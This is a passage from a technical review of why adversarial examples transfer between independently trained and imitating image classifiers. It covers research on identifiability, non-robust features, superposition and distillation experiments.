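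Unlike the clock, the pizza fails when two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. The midpoints of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 are both at the centre, although the answers are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers, no pair is exactly opposite, but some are close. The trained network used several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair nearly opposite on one circle was closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues removed circles from such a network, its accuracy fell from 100% to 91.4% with three circles left and 32.8% with one.

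Clock and pizza networks thus give the same answer for all 59² = 3,481 pairs, the only inputs the task allows. They are an awkward example for studying transfer, however, because neither network errs on any of these inputs, so they have no adversarial examples to share. The inputs are also whole numbers, which can't be changed slightly.

The networks also score the candidate answers differently, even though they choose the same one. For a circle whose angles are multiples of ω, the ideal clock gives candidate answer c the score cos(ω(a + b − c)). The pizza's score is this multiplied by |cos(ω(a − b)/2)|, so the correct answer scores lower when the two inputs are nearly opposite on the circle. Anyone who sees the scores can look for this pattern.

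Input gradients also differ between the two procedures, if the embeddings count as the input. The pizza uses only the sum of the two embeddings, so the same small change to either one has the same effect, and their gradients match. In the ideal clock, the gradients differ by the angle between the two numbers. Zhong and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.9937 between the two gradients in a network they identified as a pizza, and 0.3336 in one they identified as a clock. An attacker who could slightly change the embeddings would therefore push the networks in different directions. The pair is good evidence that models can agree on every answer and still use different methods, but it isn't an example of two models with identical maps.

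McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue instead that clock and pizza are two implementations of a single algorithm. On their account, a group of neurons in either network is tuned to one circle and narrows the answer down to a set of neighbouring candidates on that circle. Groups tuned to other circles do the same with different neighbours, and the correct answer is the one on which all the groups agree.

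In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. They grouped the neurons by circle and plotted each group's activity, before the ReLU, over all pairs of inputs. A clock should produce a ring, and a pizza should produce a filled disc. Both networks produced discs, with more than 99% of the variation in two dimensions. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in training. The gradient figures give this conclusion some support. An ideal clock should have an average cosine of about zero, so the measured 0.3336 suggests that the supposed clock network was not a pure clock.

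The dispute is partly about facts and partly about how finely to describe an algorithm. The plots count against the claim that these two networks use unrelated circuits, although the networks' scores and gradients still differ measurably. McCracken's argument depends more on the choice of description. At the coarsest level, every network that solves the task "adds modulo 59", which only restates its input-output map. Two networks that differ only in the order of their neurons count as different at the finest level. Anyone who asks whether an imitator computes like its original has to choose a level in between, preferably before looking at the results.

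### When the map fixes the weights

For ReLU networks, however, mathematicians have shown that the exact input-output map can often determine the internals. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) describes two changes that never affect a network's outputs: reordering the neurons in a layer, and multiplying everything coming into a neuron by a positive number while dividing everything going out of it by the same number. A network is called identifiable when these are the only changes that preserve its map.

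A network with one hidden layer shows why the input-output map can reveal so much about the computation inside. A neuron that computes max(0, u·x + b) outputs zero on one side of the boundary u·x + b = 0 and rises steadily on the other, so the network's output has a crease along that boundary. The crease's position gives u and b up to a common factor, and the change in slope across it gives the neuron's influence on the output. In deeper networks, a later neuron's crease bends where it crosses an earlier neuron's, which helps reveal how the layers connect.

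Rolnick and Kording's *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) used these creases to recover architectures, weights and biases, in many cases just by querying a network's output. The method fails if the owner adds noise to the outputs. In 2020, Phuong and Lampert proved a form of identifiability for networks whose layers never get wider from input to output. Grillo and Montúfar's *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) extended the result to every architecture whose input and hidden layers are at least two units wide.

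"Most" in that title refers to architectures. For each one, the theorem guarantees that some region of possible weights contains only identifiable networks, but not that training ends up there. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (2022) had already found that how freely the weights can change without affecting the output depends on their current values. For example, if a neuron never switches on, small changes to its incoming weights have no effect on the output.

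Useless neurons are not the only source of freedom. Two small networks can both compute the larger of two numbers, x and y:

- Network A: max(0, x − y) + max(0, y) − max(0, −y)
- Network B: max(0, y − x) + max(0, x) − max(0, −x)

The last two terms add up to y in network A and to x in network B. So A starts from y and adds any amount by which x exceeds it, while B starts from x and adds any amount by which y exceeds it. For x = 5 and y = 3, A computes 2 + 3 − 0 and B computes 0 + 5 − 0. The networks agree on every input, so they share every adversarial example for any classifier that uses their output as its score. But no reordering or rescaling turns A's neurons into B's. There is no linear map between their activations either, because B has a neuron whose activation changes slope abruptly at x = 0, and none of A's neurons does this. Neither network could compute the same function with fewer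 hidden neurons.

This is a clearer case than the clock and the pizza, since the maps match exactly while the intermediate quantities differ. It depends on creases that cancel perfectly, which ordinary training is unlikely to produce by chance. However, Grillo and Montúfar constructed whole regions of weights in which no neuron is redundant and the network's map still doesn't determine its internals, so not every exception to identifiability depends on such a coincidence.

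Even without the exceptions, an imitator would rarely meet the conditions for identifiability. Those results apply to networks with the same architecture that give equal outputs on every input, including inputs far from real data. Adversarial examples lie close to real data, and most attacks check only the label, which leaves much of the computation undetermined. For example, suppose a network labels an input "positive" whenever its score s is above zero. Replacing s with s + max(0, s) adds an operation and doubles the positive scores, but it never changes a label.

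Approximate agreement in probabilities doesn't guarantee the same internal computation either. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) studied models whose final layer scores each label by multiplying the activations with a vector for that label. If two such models give exactly equal probabilities on all inputs, their final-layer activations can differ only by an invertible linear map, like the matrix Q in Gupta's proof, provided the activations and label vectors vary in every available dimension. This condition requires more labels than final-layer activations. A language model with about 50,000 tokens to choose from easily has enough, but a standard ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 has 512 final activations and only ten labels.

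The guarantee fails when the probabilities are only nearly equal. Nielsen and colleagues built two models in which each label has a cluster of activations, then rearranged one model's clusters and the matching label vectors. As they made the label vectors longer, both models assigned almost all the probability to the same label for each input, and the difference between their probabilities shrank towards zero. Yet the clusters still had different neighbours, and no linear map could turn one arrangement into the other. The researchers also found very dissimilar activations in some networks trained on CIFAR-10 that performed about equally well, apparently for a similar reason. In their experiments on synthetic data, wider networks had more similar activations.

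The rearranged clusters would probably affect the results of an attack. If "cat" is next to "dog" in one model and next to "truck" in the other, a small push away from "cat" may produce a different wrong label in each. So an attack might reveal a difference that doesn't show in the models' confident answers on ordinary images.

### Agreement on the data without transfer

In the earlier toy example, two classifiers used different pixels and agreed on all the data, yet an attack on one had no effect on the other. With other weights, an attack on one can move the other's score in the opposite direction. For example, two linear classifiers might have the scores x₁ + 3x₂ and x₁ − 3x₂, where a score above zero again means "positive". If x₂ is zero in all the data, both scores equal x₁, so the classifiers agree on every data point.

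At the point (1, 0), both scores are 1. FGSM with ε = 0.3 attacks the first classifier by shifting the input by (−0.3, −0.3), which gives

- x₁ + 3x₂ = 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2
- x₁ − 3x₂ = 0.7 + 0.9 = 1.6

The attack flips the label for x₁ + 3x₂ but makes x₁ − 3x₂ more confident. A larger budget would not make the attack transfer, because a shift of (−ε, −ε) raises the score of x₁ − 3x₂ to 1 + 2ε. The cosine between the two weight vectors is −0.8, which no test on the original data could reveal.

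Ordinary training could easily produce such a pair. Each update to the weight on x₂ is proportional to x₂, so if x₂ is always zero, that weight never moves from its random starting value. One seed might leave it at 3 and another at −3. In real images, some combinations of pixels vary very little, though none is perfectly constant, and the data only weakly constrain the model in those directions.

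Queries away from the data, like those used to train Papernot's substitutes, can narrow this gap. If the original's score is x₁ + 3x₂ and the imitator's is x₁ − 3x₂, the original labels the point (1, −0.5) "negative" and the imitator labels it "positive". Retraining on the original's label would push the imitator's weight on x₂ toward the original's. Queries with x₂ = 0 give no information about that weight, so copying the original's labels on those alone wouldn't make the imitator's attacks any more likely to transfer.

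When an adversarial example transfers, both models respond to a change that moves the input away from the data, and matching test answers can't guarantee that kind of agreement. But the two networks that compute the larger of x and y would pass every transfer test even though their neurons differ. Telling them apart requires comparing their activations in a way that allows for neurons in a different order.

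## Why do models that never copied each other share adversarial examples?

Since 2014, researchers have proposed several explanations for why classifiers trained separately on similar data share adversarial examples. Some could hold even if the models had little in common beyond the data. Others require the models to depend on the same patterns in an image or to arrange their internal features similarly.

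### Similar slopes and nearby boundaries

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are "too linear to resist linear adversarial perturbation". Engineers prefer nearly linear components, such as the ReLU, because they make networks easier to train. If a network is close to linear around an image, a direction that raises the loss keeps raising it over a long distance, so the attacker needs the right direction but not an exact end point. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, explains transfer by adding that models trained for the same task learn similar functions, so a direction that raises one model's loss will probably raise another's.

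The main evidence for the linearity explanation was that one-step attacks such as FGSM work. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, reply that linearity can't be the whole explanation, because some adversarial examples violate it and less linear classifiers are no more robust. Near-linearity also only partly explains transfer. It explains why a shared direction works over a long distance, but not why two models would share a direction, since even two perfectly linear models can have perpendicular weights.

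In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured how many harmful directions two models share. For each image, they looked for mutually perpendicular changes that each fooled the source. Suppose the source's loss is linear with input gradient g, and a change of length ε must raise the loss by at least γ to cause an error. The change then needs a cosine of at least α = γ/(ε‖g‖) with g. The squared cosines between g and any set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so at most 1/α² perpendicular directions can fool the source, or 25 when α = 0.2.

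For two fully connected networks trained on MNIST, with perturbations limited to a Euclidean norm of 5, they found an average of 44 such directions per image on the source, and 25 of these also fooled the receiving network. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the source 99% of the time and the receiving network 89%. For two convolutional networks, they found an average of 15 directions on the source. Only about two of these transferred, yet random mixtures still fooled the receiving network 63% of the time. Mixtures may do better than single directions because they can align more closely with the gradient.

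All 25 directions in the overlap have a positive component along the same gradient, so they aren't 25 unrelated weaknesses. The limit on the number of directions also depends on the perturbation budget ε. Under the linear approximation, doubling ε halves α and so quadruples that limit. *PubDef* (2023) later examined 264 attacks on each of a few CIFAR-10 images and found some evidence of low-dimensional structure among attacks built on robustly trained models.

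Tramèr's group also tried an attack that searched only the region around each image where the source network is exactly linear. It fooled the source on 93% of images, but only 17% of its adversarial examples transferred, compared with 95% of those from a one-step gradient attack. The linear-region attack probably stopped too soon after crossing the source's decision boundary.

The farther apart two models' boundaries are, the farther past the first boundary an attack must go to fool the second model. Tramèr and colleagues measured this gap for a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network, moving away from each test image in three directions: towards the nearest image of another class, along an attack, and towards a random point. For most pairs of models, the gap between their boundaries was smaller than the distance from the image to either one. Between two neural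 networks, the average gap along the attack was 0.32, and an attack needed an average length of 1.64 to fool the source network. Their sum is about 2, far less than the budget of 5. When the receiving network was adversarially trained, the gap grew to 0.63, which was still too small to stop most attacks from transferring.

The models' decision boundaries were close together even in random directions, which weren't chosen to expose a shared weakness. This suggests that the models have broadly similar input-output maps around the data, but not that they have similar internals, because a logistic regression has no hidden layers to compare with the network's.

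### Attacks made from the data alone

An attacker may not need a source model. To attack classifiers that separate 3s from 7s, Tramèr and colleagues computed the difference between the average 3 and the average 7, then shifted every image along that line towards the other class. The shift, of Euclidean length 4, left the digits readable, though a faint trace of the other digit appeared in some. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network, from 99.3% to 51% for a quadratic model, which also uses products of pairs of pixels, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network.

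The researchers proved that, under one condition, this attack works on models that compute features and then take a weighted sum of them. Roughly, shifting an image in the direction from one class average to the other must also shift its features in the direction from one class average to the other. The quadratic model meets this condition, so any accurate pair of linear and quadratic classifiers for this task will share some adversarial examples. The convolutional network doesn't meet it, which may be why it lost the least accuracy.

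The same method worked on a malware detection task in which 1,000 yes-or-no features describe each app. Changing fewer than ten of these features on average lowered a neural network's accuracy to 72% and a linear model's from over 94% to 65%.

But similar data doesn't guarantee transfer. On the unaltered 3s and 7s, more than 60% of gradient attacks transferred between the linear and quadratic models. Tramèr and colleagues then changed two pixels at the centre of every image so that they had opposite signs in the 3s and the same sign in the 7s. The product of the two pixels predicted the label perfectly, but neither pixel predicted anything alone. Only the quadratic model could use this signal.

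Each model still had adversarial examples, but they no longer transferred. Flipping the sign of the two pixels fooled the quadratic model but not the linear one, and ordinary gradient attacks did the reverse. So two accurate, vulnerable models trained on the same images can fail to share adversarial examples if they rely on different patterns. The task is artificial, and the two models differ in what they can compute, so the result is weak evidence of how often this happens with real data and similar networks.

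The same attacks may fool one receiving model more often than another even if both models' input gradients are equally well aligned with the source's, because a model with larger input gradients is easier to fool. Demontis and colleagues link the size of those gradients to the model's complexity.

### Faint patterns that predict the label

Gradient alignment describes what two models share but doesn't explain why they share it. Ilyas and colleagues attribute it to patterns in the data that predict the label well but that a tiny change to the input can reverse. Training rewards any pattern that improves accuracy, whether or not a person can see it, so separately trained models pick up many of the same ones. An attack that reverses one of these patterns will then fool every model that relies on it. This would also explain why Tramèr's group found shared directions.

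"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function that turns an input into a number. Suppose there are two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is useful if the average of y·f(x) over the data is positive, which means that f tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even when an attacker changes every input, within a set limit, to make y·f(x) as low as possible. A useful non-robust feature has a clearly positive average on clean inputs and a negative one under attack.

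For example, suppose y·f(x) averages 0.5. If the attacker can lower it by only 0.1, the average stays positive at 0.4, so the feature is robust. If the attacker can lower it by 0.8, the average becomes −0.3, and the feature points to the wrong label.

To find out whether adversarial changes contain real information about labels, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong. For example, they used PGD to alter a photograph of a dog slightly until a standard ResNet-50 classified it as a frog, then added it to the set with the label "frog", though it still looked like a dog. In one version of the set, they chose each image's new label at random. In the other, they gave every class the label of the next class in the list, so all the dog images were labeled "frog".

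They trained new networks on these sets and tested them on ordinary, correctly labeled photographs. Restricted ImageNet contains animal photographs in nine broad classes.

| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary restricted ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, each class relabelled as the next | 43.7% | 64.4% |

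The last row is the most striking, because a network that learned from the visible content of those images would call every dog a frog and get almost everything wrong. To reach 43.7%, the network had to rely on the faint changes that PGD had made and apply what it learned from them to unaltered photographs. The result with random labels is slightly weaker evidence, because a later check by Gabriel Goh found that robust features could account for a small part of the accuracy. When Ilyas and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 procedure with an adversarially trained network instead of the standard one, accuracy was only 25.2% with random labels and 5.8% with shifted ones.

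A network trained on the relabelled images in effect imitates the ResNet-50, since each label is the one the ResNet-50 gives to the altered image. But people supplied the correct answers in the test, so the patterns the network learned must also occur in ordinary photographs and predict what those photographs show.

Ilyas and colleagues then connected this result to transfer. They trained five architectures on the set with shifted labels and took networks of the same architectures trained on ordinary data. The better an architecture did after training on the shifted labels, the more often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled the ordinary network of that architecture. The ordinary networks had never learned from the ResNet-50, so copying can't explain the relationship. Still, there were only five architectures, and those that process images much as a ResNet-50 does might both do better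 after training on the shifted labels and be fooled more often.

In these terms, the product of the two central pixels in Tramèr's altered digits is a useful non-robust feature that only the quadratic model can compute.

### Are non-robust features real?

In 2019, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't exploit non-robust features. According to Ilyas and colleagues, he designed the changes not to transfer, and nobody could train a good classifier on them. So some adversarial examples exploit a quirk of one model rather than a pattern in the data. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and claim only that non-robust features are one source of vulnerability.

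Nakkiran's result counts against the idea that all adversarial examples are features, but it fits quite well with the explanation that attacks transfer because models share patterns. If that explanation is right, an attack that contains no such pattern should fail on other models, as his did. His result doesn't show that every attack that transfers must contain a useful feature, since he built these examples specifically to avoid transfer.

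In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) questioned whether non-robust features should count as features. They argued that a truly useful feature should help under different kinds of training, not only when a network learns to predict labels. Their test used another type of dataset that Ilyas's group had introduced. To make each image, the researcher starts with an unrelated photograph and adjusts it until a standard network's activations just before its final scores match those for a training image. The adjusted image gets the training image's label but still looks mostly like the unrelated photograph. In the original experiment, a classifier trained on these images correctly classified 87.68% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs.

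Li and colleagues trained networks on these images in four ways. One was supervised training, which uses labels. The other three were self-supervised, so the networks learned without labels, by recognising two altered versions of the same image, filling in hidden patches, or removing noise. They trained a linear classifier on each network's activations and divided its accuracy by the accuracy with normal images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.307 for non-robust features and 0.791 for robust ones. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the ratio for non-robust features was 0.645 with supervised training but 0.141 with noise removal.

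They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. The results support that, but they don't contradict the original definition, which only requires a feature to predict the label. A faint pattern can predict the label and still be useless for filling in missing patches, so a network trained on that task would probably not keep it.

In their experiments, adversarial examples transferred well between three supervised networks with different architectures (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and Inception-v3), but poorly between a supervised and a self-supervised network, even when both used ResNet-50. Similar data and the same architecture were therefore not enough for good transfer, and the training objective mattered more than the architecture. If the independent model used for comparison was trained with a different objective from the original, its transfer rate could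 be low for that reason alone, which would make an imitator's rate look more impressive than it is.

Li and colleagues also doubt that the data alone explains vulnerability. Ilyas's group had built a robust dataset by matching the activations of an adversarially trained network. They reported that ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust classifier, with 48.20% accuracy under attack at a Euclidean budget of 0.25. Li and colleagues used a stronger attack with a maximum-norm budget of 4/255 and found almost no robustness. Accuracy was 3.52% with supervised training and 0.23% with the worst of the four methods. The budgets aren't directly comparable, but it seems that choosing the right training images doesn't by itself remove the vulnerability.

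### Too many features in too few dimensions

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, look for the shared weakness inside the network. Superposition is the idea that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, by giving each feature a direction in its activations and letting the directions overlap. Suppose feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, and all directions have length 1. When the network reads feature j from its activations h, it gets

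vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the other features. The first term is the feature's true strength, and the sum is interference. On ordinary inputs, few features are active at once, so interference stays small. An attacker can activate features in combinations that natural data never produces. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) describes a similar mechanism. It adds that networks can learn to ignore small amounts of interference, but that this protection assumes the total stays limited, which it may not during an attack.

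For example, suppose a network must identify the largest of four numbers but can store them in only two dimensions. It puts 1 and 3 at opposite ends of one axis, and 2 and 4 at opposite ends of the other. The score for class 1 is then x₁ − x₃, and the score for class 2 is x₂ − x₄. For the input (1, 0.8, 0, 0), the network correctly outputs 1. If an attacker raises x₃ to 0.3, the score for class 1 falls to 0.7, below class 2's score of 0.8, and the network outputs 2 even though x₁ is still the largest number.

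Another network might put feature 1 opposite feature 4, and feature 2 opposite feature 3. Its scores for the first two classes are then x₁ − x₄ and x₂ − x₃. The same attack leaves its score for class 1 at 1 and lowers its score for class 2 to 0.5, so the correct class leads by a wider margin. Both networks represent the same four features, but the attack doesn't transfer because the features overlap in different pairs.

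Correlations in the data can lead separate networks to arrange their feature directions in the same way. If two features are often active together, any overlap between their directions will cause frequent errors, so training should tend to keep them from interfering. Strong correlations leave few good arrangements, so networks with different seeds end up with similar ones. If the features occur independently, many arrangements work equally well, and the result depends on the seed.

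Stevinson's group tested this with small linear networks trained to identify the class with the most evidence after passing the input through a narrow layer. They recomputed the right answer after each attack and counted the attack as successful only if that answer had stayed the same. For each of three kinds of data, they trained ten networks that differed only in their random seeds and compared all 45 pairs. Attacks transferred 5% of the time when features occurred independently, 33% when they occurred in linked pairs, and 98% when correlations connected all the classes in a ring. The arrangements became more alike in the same order. With six classes in two dimensions, the similarity between networks averaged 0.18, 0.47 and 0.92.

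Vulnerability also increased with crowding. With two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. PGD's changes closely matched those predicted by the researchers' theory, with a cosine of 0.92 to 0.97, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the predicted change in a linear network is the gradient of the difference between two class scores, and PGD follows gradients.

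In 2026, other researchers repeated the toy experiments and confirmed the main findings. PGD followed the predicted directions, crowding made the networks more vulnerable, and attacks transferred more often when the data pushed networks towards similar arrangements. The effect sizes differed. For eight classes in two dimensions, accuracy under attack was 18.7% rather than the original 11.1%, which the researchers attribute to longer training. They also found that when space was tight, features that often occurred together moved onto a shared direction instead of staying separate. Correlations therefore seem to make networks converge, but not always in the way Stevinson and colleagues proposed.

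The evidence from image classifiers is less direct. Stevinson's group trained vision transformers with a narrow layer just before the final scores. In one attack that turned a truck into a car, the altered image also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse", as expected from the overlaps between the class directions. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten. The overlaps were similar across seeds, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.99 in the CIFAR-10 networks, but the group didn't test whether attacks transferred between these networks.

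Widening the layer from two dimensions to ten cut the average overlap between class directions from 0.61 to 0.12, but accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Overlap between class directions is therefore unlikely to be the main weakness of these classifiers, though interference in earlier layers might be. The researchers claim only that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

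The similarity across seeds may not hold for stronger models either. Networks that started from a transformer already trained on millions of other photographs reached close to 100% accuracy, and the order of the classes was random from one run to the next. If class overlaps control transfer, attacks should transfer less well between those networks, but this too is untested.

### What two models need to have in common

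The attack built from class averages requires the least similarity between models. It fooled four kinds of model without using any of them, so they only needed to share a task in which the class averages indicate which direction to change an input. Near-linearity makes such directions work over longer distances, and gradient alignment measures how closely two models' directions match, but we can't tell from either how the models compute their scores.

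The explanation based on non-robust features requires more, because both models have to depend on the same patterns in the input. They then share features only in the sense used by Ilyas and colleagues, in which a feature is a function of the input. Two models can respond to the same faint texture but compute that response through entirely different steps. Evidence that they share non-robust features is therefore evidence about their input-output maps near the data. Tramèr's altered digits show that models trained on the same images need not share even an input-output map in that region.

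Of these explanations, only superposition concerns the models' internals, and it requires the models to arrange their features similarly as well as share them. The two networks that identified the largest of four numbers had the same features but different adversarial examples, because they arranged those features differently. A transferred attack also can't establish that the arrangements match. Stevinson and colleagues prove that two of their linear networks have the same optimal attacks if one network's directions are a rotation of the other's. But those networks also have the same input-output map, so they would share every attack on the input anyway, as in Gupta's proof. In that setting, 98% transfer is as much a sign of similar maps as of similar internals.

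None of these causes involves copying, and together they can produce anything from almost no transfer to almost total transfer. Suppose an imitator's adversarial examples fool its original 60% of the time. If examples from independent models fool the original 5% of the time, as happened on the toy data without correlations, the imitator has probably picked up something specific to the original. If they fool it 98% of the time, as happened when correlations linked all the classes, the imitator seems to resemble the original less than a model that never queried it does.

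A raw transfer rate can't distinguish a copy from an independently trained model, so it needs to be compared with the rate for independent models trained on similar data with a similar objective, and attacked by the same method with the same budget. The baseline attacks should also target the same original, because some originals are easy to fool with examples from any model, and a high transfer rate could then be mistaken for evidence of copying.

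## How much does imitation add to what independent models already share?

In distillation, engineers train a small network, the student, to match a large, accurate one, usually known as the teacher. The student is the imitator and the teacher is the original. Distillation lets researchers compare raw transfer rates against a baseline, because they can train the same small network with and without the teacher's help, then attack both versions with the same images.

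### One small network, with and without an original to copy

Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022), in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, made this comparison on ImageNet. They altered 5,000 test photographs with five steps of iterative FGSM, aiming to change the original's answer. About 85% of the attacks worked, and the researchers kept only those. They then tried the surviving images on independent models and on imitators trained in three ways:

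- Output matching trains the imitator to reproduce the original's probabilities for each photograph.
- Mid-layer matching trains it to reproduce the original's activations at a layer near the middle of the network.
- Contrastive matching trains its activations near the output to be close to the original's for the same photograph and far from the original's for photographs of other classes.

All the models, including the imitators, also learned from the correct labels. The table gives the share of the surviving images that fooled each model.

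| Original and imitator | Independent model | Output matching | Mid-layer matching | Contrastive matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ResNet-18 | 44.2% | 52.0% | 48.3% | 50.5% |
| VGG-19, VGG-11 | 62.3% | 69.7% | 79.8% | 70.5% |
| VGG-19, ResNet-18 | 36.2% | 43.0% | 47.7% | 49.0% |
| ViT, ResNet-18 | 21.9% | 21.6% | 23.3% | 23.5% |

Excess transfer is the imitator's transfer rate minus the independent model's. In the first row, 44.2% of the images that fool the ResNet-50 also fool the independent ResNet-18, and imitation adds between 4.2 and 7.8 percentage points. That is only 7% to 14% of the 55.8-point gap between the independent model's rate and full transfer.

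The excess was larger for other pairs, at 7 to 17 points (20% to 46% of the gap) for VGG-19 and VGG-11, and 7 to 13 points (11% to 20%) for VGG-19 and ResNet-18. The highest of these figures came from mid-layer matching, which needs access to the original's activations. Someone who can only query the original is limited to something like output matching, which gave an excess of 6.8 to 7.8 points in all three pairs of convolutional networks. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, output matching gave an excess of 6.8, 9.5 and 17.4 points in three further pairs, and mid-layer matching reached 31 points in one of them.

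These estimates are fairly rough. Each ImageNet figure averages two imitators of a single original, and the 52.0% has an error bar of 2.4 points either way. The imitators might also have shown a larger excess if they had learned from the original's outputs without the correct labels.

### Does the excess come from the original?

The imitators could have been easier to fool for reasons unrelated to copying. They trained for 100 passes through the data, compared with 90 for the independent models, and learning from probabilities may change a network's gradients no matter which model supplies them. To check this, Ojha and colleagues attacked the VGG-11 models with images built against an unrelated ResNet-18. These images fooled the independent models 69.0% of the time and the imitators 70.5% to 70.7% of the time. The difference of at most 1.7 points is too small to distinguish from chance with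 two runs per method. Images built against the imitators' real original had produced a difference of 7 to 17 points. Distillation had therefore made the VGG-11 networks more vulnerable mainly to adversarial examples built against their own original.

The same control shows that raw rates can mislead. Images from the unrelated ResNet-18 fooled the output-matching imitators 70.5% of the time, slightly more often than images from the VGG-19 they had copied (69.7%). Those two rates alone give no reason to suspect that the imitators copied VGG-19. The link appears only after subtracting the rates at which the same images fooled the independent model, which were 69.0% for ResNet-18's images and 62.3% for VGG-19's. The differences are 1.5 and 7.4 percentage points.

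Accuracy doesn't explain the excess either. Distillation usually made the ResNet-18 slightly more accurate, so the researchers also tested imitators that were no more accurate than the independent model. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples still fooled these imitators more often than they fooled the independent model.

Adversarial examples also distinguished imitators from independent models better than ordinary photographs did. Training a ResNet-18 to match VGG-19's outputs raised its agreement with VGG-19 on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 75.6% to 77.2%, or 7% of the possible increase, while the transfer rate rose by 11% of the possible increase. With contrastive matching, agreement rose by 11% of the possible increase and the transfer rate by 20%.

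All these examples were built on the original and tested on the imitator, the reverse of a substitute attack. An owner who suspects a rival of copying a model can test in this direction because the owner has the original's gradients. Transfer rates can differ between directions, so the excess transfer measured here may not apply to attacks built on the imitator.

### Why copying outputs can transfer more than outputs

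With output matching, the imitator receives only the original's probabilities on ordinary photographs. It never sees the original's gradients or any adversarial examples, so it is a little surprising that it picks up any of the original's weaknesses. Ojha and colleagues suggest that the probabilities indicate how far each image is from the original's decision boundary. If an imitator reproduces those distances on enough images, its own boundary must be in roughly the same place.

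A linear imitator can recover a linear original's weights exactly. Suppose the original computes the score w·x + b from m pixels. Its m weights and threshold term b make m + 1 unknowns, and each input with a known score gives one linear equation. If m + 1 inputs don't all lie on one flat surface, their equations have a single solution, so a linear imitator that matches every score must have the original's weights and threshold.

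For example, take two pixels and an original whose score is 2x₁ + 3x₂ − 1. Three inputs are enough:

| Input | Original's score | Label | Score of another classifier, 10x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −1 | negative | −0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | positive | 9.5 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | positive | 0.5 |

The first score gives b = −1, and subtracting it from the other two gives the weights, 2 and 3. Many classifiers would give the same three labels. The one in the last column does, but the cosine between its weights and the original's is only about 0.63, so an attack built on it would do less than two-thirds of the harm of one built on the original.

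When there are two classes, probabilities give the imitator's trainer as much information as scores, because the score is log(p/(1 − p)). Labels can also reveal the boundary if the trainer can choose where to query. Queries between (0, 0) and (1, 0) would show that the label changes at x₁ = 0.5, and queries between (0, 0) and (0, 1) would show that it changes at x₂ = 1/3. Those two points determine the boundary, but not how steeply the score changes across it.

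The condition about a flat surface matters in practice. The models x₁ + 3x₂ and x₁ − 3x₂ give the same scores on data where x₂ is always zero, so even exact scores on that data would not determine the weight of x₂.

Neural networks have no such guarantee, so the researchers tested whether imitators that copied the original on one kind of image also matched its decision boundaries on other kinds. They trained an original on plain MNIST digits, digits with coloured backgrounds and digits pasted onto patches of photographs. The imitators and the independent model had the original's architecture but were trained only on the plain digits. To compare two networks, the researchers picked three images at random and measured how much the networks' regions for each label overlapped on the plane through those images, with a score of 1 meaning complete overlap.

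| Images defining the plane | Independent model | Output matching | Mid-layer matching | Contrastive matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain digits | 0.911 | 0.934 | 0.932 | 0.906 |
| Coloured backgrounds | 0.416 | 0.671 | 0.798 | 0.473 |
| Photographic backgrounds | 0.469 | 0.587 | 0.654 | 0.486 |

On plain digits the models are hard to tell apart. On coloured digits, which the imitators had never seen, output matching raised the similarity from 0.416 to 0.671. Part of this increase comes from the imitator's accuracy on coloured digits, which rose from 72.9% to 91.8%, because two models that both classify a digit correctly must agree on it. But the imitator could only have learned to classify coloured digits from the original.

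The same thing happened with recoloured photographs. An independent ResNet-18 gave a photograph and its recoloured version the same label 71.3% of the time. This rose to 82.1% for a ResNet-18 trained to match the outputs of a ResNet-50 that had trained on recoloured photographs, although the imitator's own training included none. When the ResNet-50 had not trained on recoloured photographs, the imitator's figure was 74.0%. Imitation can therefore transfer parts of the input-output map well outside the images used for copying. All these tests compare outputs, so they don't show whether the models' internal computations match.

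### Many imitators are poor copies

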